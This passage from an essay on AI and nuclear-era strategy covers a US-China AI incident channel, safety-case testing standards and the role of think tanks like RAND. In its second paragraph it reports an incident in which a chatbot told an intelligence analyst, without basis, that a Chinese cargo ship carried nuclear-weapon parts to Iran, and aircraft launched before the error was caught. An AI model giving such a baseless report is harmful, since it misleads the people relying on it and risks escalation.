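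Protected nuclear forces may help here too. Horowitz (2026) thinks that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A government that expects its missiles to survive an attack can give its officers time to question a computer's output.

An incident in the spring of 2026 showed how much can depend on having time to check a chatbot's report. According to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a CNN report, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon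 declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

CNN published the story on 18 September. On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the Chinese government confirmed this the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has linked the channel to the ship, and the dates alone do not prove a connection.

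Compared with the 1963 hotline, the AI channel is still mostly a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. But as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to the Chinese article, the two sides also had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report.

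AI companies could play a modest part after an accident. A government would want to convince its rival that a model had malfunctioned, and the people who trained the model could help explain how, but only if the military let them see its records.

### How safe is safe enough

The two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The companies know most about testing, but one of the sharpest objections to their playing the strategists' part also concerns testing.

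Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers are lowering safety standards that engineers established during the nuclear age. Engineers building a safety-critical system first specify what it must do and how often it may fail. Under the most demanding level of one common standard, it may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The engineers then write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system meets its limit. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies for using the same term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or specifying a particular use.

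The maximum acceptable failure rate determines how much testing is enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 times, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. If the limit is one failure in ten, 29 are enough. The trials also have to resemble the real job, so a high score on general puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model would pick out targets.

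Khlaaf and Myers West take their view of the expert's role from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the wartime bomb project. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and the public, through its representatives, should decide how much of it to accept. Many of the nuclear strategists would not meet this standard either. McNamara's staff, for example, decided how much of the Soviet population the United States had to be able to kill largely from the point where a curve flattened.

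Their 2025 paper also doubted that AI could do much of military value, and models have become far more capable since. That does not weaken their main point, because a very capable model can still fail more often than a commander or the public would accept. But the paper does not show that the companies lowered any standard the Pentagon was enforcing for such models. The Pentagon chooses how to test what it buys, so it shares the blame if the tests are too weak.

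### Whether institutes fit the part better

RAND has returned to the subject, and no longer depends on the Air Force for money. It started the work behind *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and gifts. The funders of its centre on the geopolitics of AGI include the charitable bodies Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy, and RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Donors can still choose which subjects to support and whose grants to renew, so RAND could be slowly captured without anyone acting dishonestly. But RAND does not sell AI models, and it can publish papers that AI companies dislike.

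RAND's recent work often resembles its bomber base studies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI, whoever is ahead in the AI race. It does not propose a way to win the race or slow it down. A government can follow this advice, like the advice in R-290, without its rival's consent.

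Institutes lack access. The Air Force opened its plans and intelligence to RAND, but the knowledge an analyst would now need is split between companies that hold the models and a military that holds the records of their use. Institutes also compete with the companies for staff. Shaw and colleagues say few people understand both AI and weapons, and some AI companies are already hiring them. Matias would like governments, universities, non-profit bodies and auditing firms to offer secure jobs in independent testing, as they do for medicine, cars and food. He admits that independent researchers like himself have a financial interest in this too.

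A sensible division of the work would have companies build safeguards and disclose faults, institutes compare policies and criticise the companies' claims, and governments decide which risks to accept. Daley suggests that agencies, companies, chip makers and independent scientists test ways to monitor computing, in unofficial exercises if necessary, before anyone negotiates a treaty. He cites as a precedent an international group of scientists who worked for two decades on ways to detect nuclear tests. Many of their methods went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. He thinks AI allows far less time.
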